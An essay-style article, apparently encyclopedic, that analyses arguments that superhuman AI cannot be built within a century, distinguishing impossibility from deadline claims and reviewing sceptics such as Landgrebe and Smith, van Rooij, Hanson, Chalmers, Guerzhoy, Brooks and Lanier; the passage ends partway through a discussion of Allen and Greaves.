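# Arguments that superhuman AI cannot be built within a century

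## What exactly is being claimed, and by whom?

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a field of research in the mid-1950s, and several of its founders expected machines to match people within a generation. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "doing any work a man can do", but they were not. Funders lost patience in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and by the 1990s many researchers avoided the phrase "human level" for fear of sounding like dreamers.

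The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose denied that computers could ever have the full range of human intelligence. More recent skeptics include philosophers, cognitive scientists, an economist and a co-founder of Microsoft. Some say that a machine as intelligent as a person can never exist, while others think it is possible but at least a hundred years away. Evidence for the second claim may not support the first, though people often treat them as mild and strong versions of the same opinion.

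### What the machine would have to do

Human-level AI means a machine that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people do. "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, usually means the same thing. Superhuman AI means a machine that clearly exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive work. Any superhuman AI is also human-level, so an argument that rules out human-level AI rules out superhuman AI too. An argument that AI performance is capped near that of the best humans would rule out only superhuman AI.

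Chess shows why the words "nearly all" matter. Programs have played better chess than any person for decades, yet a chess program meets neither definition. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, point out that such a program deals only with a fixed board, a limited number of pieces and a small set of rules. A human player can also work out why an opponent left the room angry, and later write the scene into a novel. The difference was not always obvious. The economist Robin Hanson, interviewed in 2019 by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*), recalled people in the 1960s saying that if they could solve chess they could certainly do anything.

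Even theorem-proving, which many people regard as the summit of abstract thought, is not a sufficient test of human-level AI. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok 2026) quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote in September 2026 that he never again expects to prove a theorem because anyone needs him to. He still unloads the dishwasher, but that hardly counts against human-level AI, which concerns cognitive work. A machine that could out-prove every living mathematician would still not be human-level if it were unable to run a small shop.

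If the test is whether AI can do nearly all paid work, the standard is higher still, and forecasters give later dates. Hanson told AI Impacts that survey respondents gave dates roughly twice as far off when asked about most people losing their jobs as when asked about computers doing almost everything. In a later survey of AI researchers, the typical date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 69 years earlier than the typical date for the automation of every occupation. With a gap that large, the claim "not within a hundred years" can be plainly false on one wording and nearly true on another.

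Some critics also use their own standards. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, define intelligence as the capacity to respond adequately to a new situation without preparation. Someone who accepts that definition could grant that a heavily trained machine does most office jobs well and still deny that it is intelligent. Van Rooij and colleagues ask their imaginary engineer to produce behaviour that people might show in a given situation. A machine that gave the right answer where everyone goes wrong would not meet that standard. Neither standard is unreasonable, but a proof that no machine can meet one of them would not settle whether machines will do the work that people do now.

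### Never, not within a century, not soon

Let *T* be the year in which human-level AI first appears, with *T* infinite if it never does. The impossibility claim is that *T* is infinite. A deadline claim is that *T* is later than some stated year, which is 2126 for a deadline a century from now. The weakest claim, "not likely soon", is that an early *T* is improbable, without ruling it out.

The impossibility claim entails every deadline claim, since a machine that never arrives won't arrive by 2045 or by 2126. No deadline claim entails the impossibility claim, however remote the deadline. If the machine were first built in 2127, for example, the century claim would be true and the impossibility claim false. A deadline claim does entail the same claim for any earlier deadline, so showing that the machine won't arrive by 2126 also shows that it won't arrive by 2045. Someone who has shown only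 that it won't arrive by 2045 must still rule out the next 81 years to establish the century claim.

Forecasts are easy to mistake for deadline claims because both include dates. Suppose human-level AI has a 1-in-200 chance of arriving each year, which makes the expected wait two hundred years. The chance that it arrives within the first hundred years is then 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%, so a person could expect a two-century wait and still think the century claim might well be wrong. Hanson used the 1-in-200 figure in his interview with AI Impacts, though he thinks a constant yearly chance makes early arrival look too probable, because innovation mostly comes in many small steps.

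Survey answers can also be mistaken for claims of impossibility. In polls from 2012 and 2013, 16.5% of experts answered "never" when asked for the year by which they would be 90% confident that human-level AI had arrived. Someone who thought such a machine 85% likely to be built eventually would also have to answer "never", since their confidence would not reach 90% for any year. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, a forum post about a large survey of AI experts, quoted a more recent analysis in which the median expert put the chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. That leaves a substantial 20% chance of something close to the century claim, but it isn't evidence that experts think such machines are impossible.

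The weaknesses of present systems establish neither claim. Even if every AI system now in use failed badly at some ordinary task, a different design, or the same design with more training, might succeed. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, although they think developers' test scores are badly inflated. They write that their own claim is "modal and universal", meaning that it covers every possible machine, whereas a failed test concerns one measuring instrument. They add that showing a test overstated an ability does not show that the ability is absent.

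An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. For example, someone might argue that nobody can build a machine with a given ability before science understands how the brain produces that ability, that science will not understand how the brain produces general intelligence before 2126, and that therefore nobody will build a machine with general intelligence before 2126. This argument is valid but not sound, because its first premise is false. Programmers built machines that beat every chess champion without a theory of how champions think. Another argument is that no machine will ever match a person, because today's systems make mistakes that no child would make. That premise may well be true, but the conclusion does not follow from it.

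A bad argument can still have a true conclusion. Finding a flaw in a proof that human-level AI is impossible removes one reason to believe it is impossible, but isn't evidence that it will arrive next year.

### Who holds which view

Only one of the four most common positions in this debate is an impossibility claim. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argued in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system that produces intelligence. The University at Buffalo press release *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule* (2022) compared human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine and reported their view that engineers could not even match the cognitive performance of a crow. In October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith still called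 AGI "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith are less consistent about what they mean by "impossible". In the University at Buffalo release, Smith said a machine could not achieve AGI "even in principle". Four years later, he and Landgrebe argue that nobody can obtain the equations and starting conditions needed to compute the behaviour of a system like the brain. They do not claim that the behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had them. This is still a claim about all future time, but it now depends on what people, and the methods they devise, can find out, as well as on what computers can do.

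The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, her colleague Olivia Guest and four co-authors start from an assumption much more favourable to AI, that thinking is a form of computation. They call human-level AI "possible in principle but provably infeasible", because they hold that learning it from examples of human behaviour is intractable, meaning that it can be done in principle but the computation required grows too fast with the size of the problem to be practical. They mainly argue against the machine-learning approach, in which engineers train a program on data, and the only time span they mention is "the next few decades or so". They also argue against people who say that AGI is inevitable. Their paper tries to show both that AGI is not inevitable and that it will not happen, which is considerably harder to show.

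In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves (2011) responded to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that a "singularity", the point at which ever smarter machines surpass all human abilities, would arrive by about 2045. They accepted that a singularity "might one day occur" but thought it was very far off, because the necessary software would first require a deep scientific understanding of the mind. Allen thought it unlikely even by the end of this century. Their claim is therefore about a deadline, and it is firm about 2045 but more tentative about 2100. In *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a short reconstruction of the argument, AI Impacts considers only the 2045 date and finds that the article gives too little support for its premises about the pace of research for a reader to judge them.

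Hanson is the forecaster of the group. He left physics for AI research in the 1980s after reading about dramatic demonstrations, spent nine years at it, and concluded that such demonstrations appear every decade and reveal little about how far AI still has to go. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he guessed that in twenty years AI had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level abilities, at least in the areas he knew best. At a steady pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. In a 2019 interview, he estimated at least one century and perhaps several.

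A few years later, when the language model GPT-3 was still current, Hanson gave a median date of roughly 2150, with wide uncertainty, in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* He said he was "pretty sure" that the machine would not come within thirty years. Half of his probability lay before 2150, and some of it must have lain within the century, so he did not rule out such a machine within a century and was confident only about the next few decades. The question he was answering also set a high bar, since it asked for a machine that matched or exceeded most humans in every intellectual domain, and falling short in a single domain would be enough to delay the date.

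Milder sceptics, who once included Aaronson, have made the weakest claim. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a blog post replying to Kurzweil's book, he allowed that people might have superintelligent AI within a century and argued only that this was less likely than his fellow enthusiasts supposed. In September 2026 he wrote, in a passage that Tabarrok reproduces, that the singularity seems to have started already and is "just wildly unevenly distributed". He could change his view without retracting a claim of impossibility, because he had never made one.

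### What AI can do in December 2026

AI systems now prove new theorems, write working software and carry out long tasks at a computer with little help. Even Landgrebe and Smith describe language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text, as very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised systems equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions about future events, and that general-purpose models are only about six months behind. Researchers don't yet know how far that success extends to less standard questions, such as what would follow if a given party won an election. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that nearly everyone who made forecasts over the past eighteen months expected slower progress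 than occurred, and that the professional forecasters with the best records in geopolitics made some of the largest errors. Still, no machine yet does nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Machines struggle mostly with messy work, where goals are vague, other people are involved and nobody can quickly check the result. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), a podcast episode recorded in July, lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Attempts to measure it include simulated vending-machine businesses, and a real café and shop whose AI managers must deal on their own with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

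## What would a valid argument have to show?

The century claim covers every method that anyone might try before 2126, so the failure of one method does not establish it. To argue for it from the difficulty of the task, a sceptic needs five things:

1. a fixed target, which states what the machine must do, how well and at what cost;
2. a complete list of routes, meaning ways of arriving at such a machine;
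3. for each route, the least it needs in computing power, data, money, labour and scientific knowledge;
4. the most of these that anyone could have by the deadline;
5. a demonstration that the need exceeds the supply on every route, at every date up to the deadline.

In symbols, let *R* be the set of routes and *D* the deadline. Write *N(r, t)* for the least that route *r* needs in year *t*, and *S(t)* for the most that anyone could supply in that year. The central premise is then:

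∀*r* ∈ *R*, ∀*t* ≤ *D*: *N(r, t)* > *S(t)*

In words, the premise is that for every route and every year up to the deadline *D*, the need is greater than the supply. Some routes can trade one resource for another, such as more computing for less data, so the premise must mean that no available mix would be enough. If the list of routes is complete, then *T*, the year human-level AI first appears, is later than *D*. The impossibility claim requires the same inequality for every future year.

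The argument fails if supply catches up with need on even one route in any year of the century. That would not prove that superhuman AI will arrive that year, because somebody would still have to build it.

### Filling in the parts

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that a claim about AGI has no definite meaning until the person making it states which tasks count, how often each comes up, what counts as success and what resources the machine may use. Suppose the test is to succeed at 95% of the tasks in an ordinary working week, and a machine fails only at negotiating. It passes if negotiations make up 2% of the week's tasks and fails if they make up 6%. Leaving the mix of tasks open therefore lets a sceptic conclude that any machine falls short and an enthusiast conclude that it has succeeded.

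The list of routes is harder to complete. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) names four: writing the program directly, emulating a brain, evolving programs through variation and selection, and machine learning. He doubts that direct programming will succeed, rules out none of the others, and adds that there may be more. The list must also include combinations, since engineers might use partial brain scans to improve a program that they then train on data. Methods not yet invented cannot be listed individually, so the list needs an entry for "anything else", and the argument must give a reason to think that nothing in that entry will produce superhuman AI within a century.

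A general law could replace the list by ruling out many routes at once. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treat impossibility results as a kind of prediction. Their example is the conservation of energy, which implies that no perpetual motion machine will work, whatever its design. Landgrebe and Smith attempt a similar argument. If every computer program implements a mathematical model, as they argue, and nobody can obtain an adequate model of the systems that produce intelligence, then no route that ends in a computer program can succeed.

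Mathematicians have proved many limits that bear on AI, but few would show that superhuman AI cannot be built. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of such theorems and conjectures, and finds that some are too specific or rest on unstated assumptions that limit their use. The survey assumes that intelligent behaviour is computable. Many of the theorems restrict what people can prove, predict or guarantee about an AI system, not whether they can build one.

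The third part must establish the least resources that would be enough. A working method shows that the resources it uses are enough, but not that anything less would fail. Estimates of the minimum are very imprecise. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the human brain at 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, and thought it 80% likely that a machine able to do human work would need between 10,000 times less and 10,000 times more than that. That range spans a factor of at least a hundred million.

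The amount of computing needed can also fall as methods improve, so an estimate based on today's methods may not hold later. Suppose the most efficient known method needs a million times more computing than anyone can afford, and affordable computing doubles every five years. Closing the gap takes twenty doublings, or about a century, so the century claim just about holds. If better methods also halve the requirement every five years, the gap closes in about fifty years, half a century sooner than a sceptic would predict by assuming that the requirement stays fixed.

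### Several unlikely routes

Few people can claim certainty about whether superhuman AI can be built within a century, so most real arguments are probabilistic. Suppose there are three routes to it, and each has an 80% chance of failing within that time. If the routes are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Someone could therefore reasonably expect each route to fail but be only about 51% confident that all three will.

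The routes may not be independent, but whatever the dependence, the probability that all three stay closed is between 40% and 80%. Each route has a 20% chance of opening. If no two ever open together, those chances add up to 60%, which leaves a 40% probability that all three stay closed. If they open only together, perhaps because they all depend on the same advance in cheap computing, the probability that all three stay closed is 80%. Real routes probably share obstacles, which favours the upper part of the range.

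If the three routes are independent, each must be 98.3% likely to stay closed for us to be 95% confident that all three will. That leaves each route about a 1 in 5,800 chance of opening per year, averaged over a century. With ten independent routes, each must be 99.5% likely to stay closed. Such figures might be defensible for a route that would break a law of physics, but they are hard to defend for one that merely looks expensive or that nobody has managed to make work.

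Multiplying probabilities helps the sceptic's case against any single route to superhuman AI, because the route works only if every necessary step succeeds. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued this way against AGI by 2043. They estimated a probability for each of ten steps, including inventing the algorithms (60%), finding a way for machines to learn faster than people (40%), getting running costs below $25 an hour (16%), producing cheap and capable robots (60%) and avoiding derailment by war (70%). The product of all ten is 0.4%.

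Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they checked their work for two errors. One is treating the steps as unrelated. If someone has already invented the algorithms, for example, investors will pay for far more chip factories than they would today, so the estimated chance of having enough chips should assume that the algorithms exist. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they made this adjustment, and that it raised some probabilities and lowered others, since they also expect war and regulation to become more likely as AGI approaches.

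The other error is to overlook a way around a step. If a step has a 40% chance of success and an independent detour has a 30% chance, the chance of getting past the step is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58%, which raises the final product by almost half. They think their steps are general enough to allow for detours, but that is difficult to check for methods nobody has thought of.

Much of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's result also comes from their target, which requires machines to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, on a large scale and for what human workers cost. They give a 24% chance that both the algorithms and the fast learning will be achieved by 2043. Most of the fall from 24% to 0.4% comes from costs, robots, chip production and possible disasters. A machine could do nearly all human cognitive work in one expensive data centre without overcoming all of those obstacles. They also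 say that AGI is possible and expect much better odds after 2043, so their calculation cannot simply be extended to a century.

### The argument from the existing brain

The shortest reply to the impossibility claim is that human intelligence already exists and, as far as biologists can tell, is produced by physical processes. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) argues that the whole human population proves that a machine could do everything people do, since the population can do it all if each task goes to somebody who is good at it. One brain would not prove this, because no single brain can do everything. The paper also argues that there is little reason to think brains are close to the limit of what is possible. People can play noughts and crosses perfectly, but computer programs have shown that human players were nowhere near perfect at Go.

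Machines are also free of some of the brain's constraints. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip runs through about two billion cycles a second. A brain has to fit in a skull that can pass through the birth canal, but a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. AI Impacts concludes that superhuman AI is very likely to be physically possible. It uses "superhuman" for systems that match people at virtually everything and clearly beat them at some things, which is a lower bar than clearly beating the best people at nearly everything.

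Something can be physically possible yet beyond anyone's power to bring about. AI Impacts gives the example of a waterfall in which every drop moves exactly as the water of Niagara Falls did over the past ten minutes. This must be possible, because it has just happened, but people may never be able to arrange it again. They would need to know where all the water was and place it precisely enough that tiny errors did not grow. AI Impacts thinks these difficulties do not apply to intelligence, and points out that existing AI techniques produce systems with many human-like abilities. It treats this as strong evidence, but not proof, that people can build such a machine.

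Landgrebe and Smith attack the argument at this point. As strict materialists, they accept that the brain is physical. The version of the argument they consider relies on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. They reply that this principle is a conjecture, and that nobody can measure everything a simulation of one brain would require, which includes the state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They say that even a perfect simulation would follow only one course of events in an open world and would not predict what came next.

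These are good objections to a particle-by-particle copy, but the argument from the existing brain does not depend on such a copy. Any two people's brains differ in the position of almost every particle, yet both people can do a job. People cannot predict an open world either, so a machine that coped with it only as well as they do would still be human-level. Landgrebe and Smith need to show that every coarser model of the brain, and every machine not modelled on the brain, would leave out something essential.

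### Chalmers's premises and his dates

Chalmers wanted anyone who rejected machine superintelligence to have to say which premise was false. In slightly simplified form, his argument has three:

1. Machines at least as intelligent as an average person will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. If they do, machines more intelligent than any person will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If those exist, machines that surpass the cleverest person by as much as that person surpasses a mouse will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

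He gives two arguments that human-level machines will arrive. The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine, people will before long be able to emulate it, and an emulation would behave intelligently. The evolutionary argument is that evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence, so engineers who can think ahead should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

Several well-known objections to AI do not show this. Penrose and Dreyfus argued against AI on conventional computers, but Chalmers allows for other kinds of machine. If brains use some unusual physical process, engineers might be able to use it too. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that a machine that perfectly copied human behaviour might still lack a mind. Chalmers sets this aside and measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because he thinks machines that acted superintelligently would transform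 the world whether or not they understood anything. He thinks an objector would do better to claim that something non-physical in the mind affects behaviour and cannot be reproduced. He finds little evidence for that, though he does not regard the matter as settled.

Someone who expects human-level machines but not superhuman ones has to deny that the first would lead to the second. Chalmers defends the step from one to the other by arguing that engineers will probably reach human level by a method they can extend. Some methods can't be extended. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses, and improving a brain emulation only makes it a more faithful copy. The makers of a learning program, however, can usually improve its algorithm or train it for longer. A sceptic could argue that humans are already at or near a peak of possible intelligence,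 though Chalmers considers this unlikely.

The phrase "absent defeaters" allows many exceptions. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources, and others are motivational, such as a loss of interest or a successful ban. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely obstacle to superintelligence. If every government banned the research and enforced the ban until 2126, the century claim could come true even if the machine were not especially hard to build. Chalmers also conceded that the line between a defeater and a lack of capacity is vague, because a shortage of resources can count as either.

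Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half. When the critic Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain might be too complex to emulate in time, Chalmers proposed a deliberately cautious timetable in *The Singularity: A Reply*. Researchers would learn to simulate individual cells and their connections well by the end of this century, then take another century for whatever internal structure remained and a third for the body and its environment. He called these figures "seat-of-the-pants estimates". If they were right, and nobody found a faster route, human-level AI would arrive around 2300, so the century claim would be true even though the impossibility claim was false.

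*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared AI to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people mastered it. Those animals had shown it just as clearly in 1500, when a prediction that people would not master it within a century would have been right.

Shulman and Bostrom add a subtler reason why the brain's existence is weak evidence about when AI could be built. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it did evolve. Its evolution here therefore cannot by itself show whether intelligence evolves easily or only with extraordinary luck. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from such evidence. One rule favours theories on which more observers exist, which makes easy evolution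 much more probable. Under the main alternatives, intelligence could still be extremely hard to evolve, although the evidence rules out many particular versions of that idea.

Even if evolution found intelligence without much luck, a forecaster would still have to explain why engineers will find it soon. Shulman and Bostrom note that the evolutionary argument alone doesn't justify optimism about engineers. Rerunning evolution on computers might take more computing power than another century of progress would provide. They still conclude that the evolutionary record should make people more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

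### Four steps that do not follow

Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for the hidden assumptions in any prediction about AI, because people often disagree about those assumptions. Four gaps recur in arguments that human-level AI will not arrive. A sceptic can close each gap by adding a premise, but that premise is usually the part of the argument that most needs defending.

The simplest argument infers that no method exists because no method is known. Suppose the engineers at a laundry don't know how to make a robot fold fitted sheets, and the owner concludes that no robot ever will. The conclusion would follow if the engineers already knew every possible method, but that is a lot to assume over a hundred years.

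Another mistake is to conclude that human-level AI is impossible because one route to it is closed. Suppose that scanning a living brain in enough detail would always destroy it, and that nobody will ever agree to be scanned. That would at most rule out the route that begins with a scan of a living brain. A program trained on text and video needs no scan.

People also generalize from the limits of current techniques to all techniques. If every office assistant program on sale lost track of a project after three months, none of them should run a two-year construction job, but a later machine might be able to. Similarly, in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that single-layer neural networks cannot represent certain functions. Their proof is correct but does not apply to networks with many layers.

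An argument that relies on a problem being hard in general must also show that it is hard in the case at hand. As far as anyone knows, finding the shortest route through any set of towns becomes extremely laborious as the number of towns grows. A computer can still plan deliveries for a bakery with forty customers, most of them on the same few streets, whose owner would be happy with a route 2% longer than the best one.

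It is easy to make the same mistake with the "no free lunch" theorems. François Chollet, the creator of the neural-network software Keras, used them to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The theorems imply that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. In a reply published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky used a coin to explain why this result matters so little. Laplace's rule of succession, an old rule for predicting tosses, puts the chance of heads after *M* heads and *N* tails at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two thirds.

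Averaged over every possible sequence of tosses, the rule does no better than guessing, since for every sequence that continues a pattern there is another that breaks it. But real coins keep whatever bias they have, so the rule learns the bias and does well. An intelligent machine likewise needs to work only in a world with regularities. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a similar argument by the computer scientist Bruce Edmonds. His result rules out an intelligence that beats all others in every circumstance, but not one that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

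### Guerzhoy's five types

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they appeal to. He considers language models that produce text one piece at a time, and takes human-level use of language as the target. The table lists his five types of argument and the routes each would rule out if true.

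| Type | What the sceptic claims about human-level language | What it would close |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputability | No ordinary computer can produce it, however long it runs | Every route that ends in an ordinary computer |
| Intractability | A computer could produce it in principle, but the work grows too fast to be practical | The same routes, provided that the cases met in practice are among the hard ones |
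| Unlearnability | A computer could produce it efficiently, but a language model cannot learn to do so from a feasible amount of data | Training language models on data |
| Insufficient representational capacity | Language models cannot represent what the task requires, however much training they get | That design of program |
| Category error | Producing such language is not a computational process at all | Perhaps nothing, if a machine can give the same answers by other means |

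Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof is an uncomputability argument. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human thought requires solving the "frame problem", roughly working out which of one's beliefs an event leaves unchanged, and that this is intractable in general. Because nobody says that people always solve the exact problem, Guerzhoy reads Fodor as claiming only that human-level language *may* be intractable. He separates such conjectures from definite claims because definite claims need proof. A conjecture can lower someone's confidence that human-level AI will arrive without showing that it won't.

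Arguments that sound similar can make different kinds of claims. The description of language models as "stochastic parrots" likens them to older programs that chose each word by looking at a fixed number of previous ones. Those programs could not add two numbers of arbitrary length, so Guerzhoy treats the comparison as a claim about capacity. The computer scientist Yann LeCun objects that language models lack a model of the world. Mathematicians have proved that large enough neural networks can represent a very wide range of functions, so Guerzhoy takes the question here to be whether a network can learn such a model from text.

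He finds that surprisingly many sceptical arguments come down to learnability in this way, including that of van Rooij and her colleagues, whose proof he disputes elsewhere. These arguments can rule out only one route to superhuman AI. The feasible amount of data can also change a good deal in a hundred years.

Arguments from intractability and unlearnability usually depend on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which means, roughly, that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but no efficient method for finding them. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture, but nobody has proved it. Guerzhoy points out that physical processes on Earth produced creatures with language. If producing them is intractable given P ≠ NP, then either the conjecture is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth, and he finds it easier to doubt the conjecture.

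A sceptic could also accept P ≠ NP, deny that the origin of human language was a miracle, and still think that engineers will lack the resources to repeat evolution's search by 2126. These views are consistent because intractability concerns how quickly the work grows as problems get larger, and evolution had to solve this problem at only one size, with a planet and billions of years to do it. This position fits the century claim much better than the impossibility claim.

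Guerzhoy concludes that even the arguments he can state mathematically are far from proof, usually because cognitive scientists know too little about what people do, or because the mathematics concerns the worst cases rather than typical ones. He expects that if anyone ever builds a machine with human-level language, it will happen before anyone proves it possible.

### Who has to prove what

How much a sceptic must prove depends on what the sceptic asserts. Suppose an enthusiast puts the chance of human-level AI by 2045 at 90%. A critic who finds a serious gap in the reasoning can reject that figure without offering another, and need not consider every route to such AI. But a sceptic who says there is a 95% chance that no such machine will exist by 2126 is making a bold forecast of their own, and needs all five parts of the argument or a general law that replaces them.

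Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, keeps to the easier task of doubting that self-improving machines will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. One of his reasons is that good ideas tend to become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, he notes, the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of eighteen, and chips kept improving at their usual pace because companies spent vastly more on research. He says outright that his reasons do not make such rapid growth in intelligence physically impossible. He argues that its advocates need to give strong arguments for it, and he thinks they have not done so. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, so his paper offers little help to anyone defending the claim that superhuman AI cannot be built within a century.

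People who forecast early arrival also have to justify their forecasts. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asks how good a forecasting method has to be before people should take seriously the prospect of world-changing AI this century. If a method falls short of that standard, the date remains uncertain, but that does not make a late date probable.

Chalmers asks opponents of superintelligence to say which premise of his argument fails or which defeater they expect, and he asks proponents to give reasons to think that no such obstacle exists. He counted seven wholehearted sceptics across the 26 commentaries on his paper. Three of them engaged with his premises in detail.

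## Is the software too hard to write?

Many sceptics accept that computers will keep getting faster but argue that people will not write the software for human-level AI in time, however good the hardware becomes. This software-difficulty premise combines the beliefs that programmers' methods improve slowly and that the job is far too big for slow improvement to be enough. Kurzweil recalled in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011) that critics earlier than Allen and Greaves had told him that hardware might be expanding exponentially but software was "stuck in the mud".

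### Essence and accident

The classic explanation of slow improvement is *No Silver Bullet* (1986), by Frederick Brooks, who had managed the writing of IBM's mainframe operating system in the 1960s. Brooks argued that no single invention would make programmers ten times more productive within a decade.

Some of the difficulty of programming comes from the tools, such as a clumsy language or a machine that takes hours to return a result. Brooks called this accidental difficulty. Essential difficulty comes from the program itself and remains however good the tools are. A payroll system, for instance, has to follow hundreds of tax rules and union agreements that differ from place to place for no deep reason. Hardly any two parts are alike, the rules change every year, and nobody can draw all of it on a sheet of paper as an architect draws a house.

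Suppose accidental difficulties take up a share *a* of programmers' time. Tools that removed all of them would multiply output by 1/(1 − *a*). If the share is one half, output doubles, and a tenfold gain requires a share of nine-tenths. Brooks doubted that the share was still so high, since programmers had already removed the worst accidental difficulties. High-level languages, which let them write something like algebra instead of machine instructions, had raised productivity at least fivefold. By the same formula, those languages had removed at least four-fifths of the work.

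Fred Brooks expected little help from AI. He wrote that the hard part of building software is "deciding what to say, not saying it", and that customers usually cannot describe what they want until they have tried a version of it. He thought a machine that helped people write code, but not decide what it should do, would bring only marginal gains.

Brooks was writing about single inventions and single decades, and he was less gloomy about many inventions together. He thought a steady effort to develop the promising ones should bring a tenfold improvement. If each such improvement took 25 years, programmers would be 10,000 times more productive after a century. His one prediction without a time limit was that software would never have "twofold gains every two years". But doubling every two years for a century multiplies productivity by 2^50, or about a quadrillion, so progress could fall far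 short of that and still be enormous.

He also pointed out that a program costs money to develop but almost nothing to copy, so having *n* users multiplies its developers' productivity by *n*. Human-level AI is an extreme case, because somebody has to write the program only once.

In *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay published by Edge at the turn of the century, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier went further and described software as getting worse. He proposed a reverse of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In his version, programs grow slower and more bloated until they use up the chips' gains. His new laptop, though far better in every respect than the one he had ten years earlier, took all night to index his files for searching, while the old one had taken about an hour.

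Part of Lanier's explanation is that the work a program does often grows faster than the data it handles. Suppose the new laptop was 60 times faster than the old one and held 60 times as many files, and that the work of indexing grew as the 1.5th power of the number of files. The work would then be about 465 times as great, and indexing that took an hour on the old laptop would take nearly eight hours on the new one. The other part is what he called brittleness. Software "breaks before it bends", so programmers keep old code that they dare not change and pile new code around it.

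The laptop was doing a much bigger job, so the example does not show that programs had got worse at the same job. Brittleness is a real weakness of programs made of exact instructions, since one wrong character can stop them. Lanier complained that such programs have to be perfect "in a universe that prefers statistics". Today's AI programs, however, are largely statistical, and a slight change to one of the billions of numbers inside a language model rarely makes a visible difference. Lanier granted that speech recognition, which had long relied on statistical learning, had improved. The ordinary code that trains and runs a language model is still as brittle as any other code.

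### Allen and Greaves's argument

Brooks and Lanier were writing about software in general. Allen and Greaves applied the premise to human-level AI in particular, and AI Impacts has set out their reasoning in steps. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. To get that software, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch.
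3. Scientists are unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045, because they have barely started and their progress is irregular.
4. Engineers are unlikely to duplicate a brain by 2045, because even a good scan is not enough without knowledge of how the parts behave.
5. AI researchers are unlikely to create an equivalent from scratch by 2045, because they are far from doing so and their progress is not accelerating.
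6. Human-level AI is therefore unlikely by 2045.

The argument is structured correctly for a claim about a deadline, since Allen and Greaves list the routes and try to rule out each one. "From scratch" covers every method that neither copies the brain nor starts from a theory of it, so the list is complete. Step 5 therefore has to rule out a vast range of methods, including ones that nobody had thought of in 2011, but it is the step for which they gave the least evidence.

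They supported step 4 with a comparison quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer would also need to know how the parts work together. The comparison is a fair warning about plans to run a brain scan as a program.

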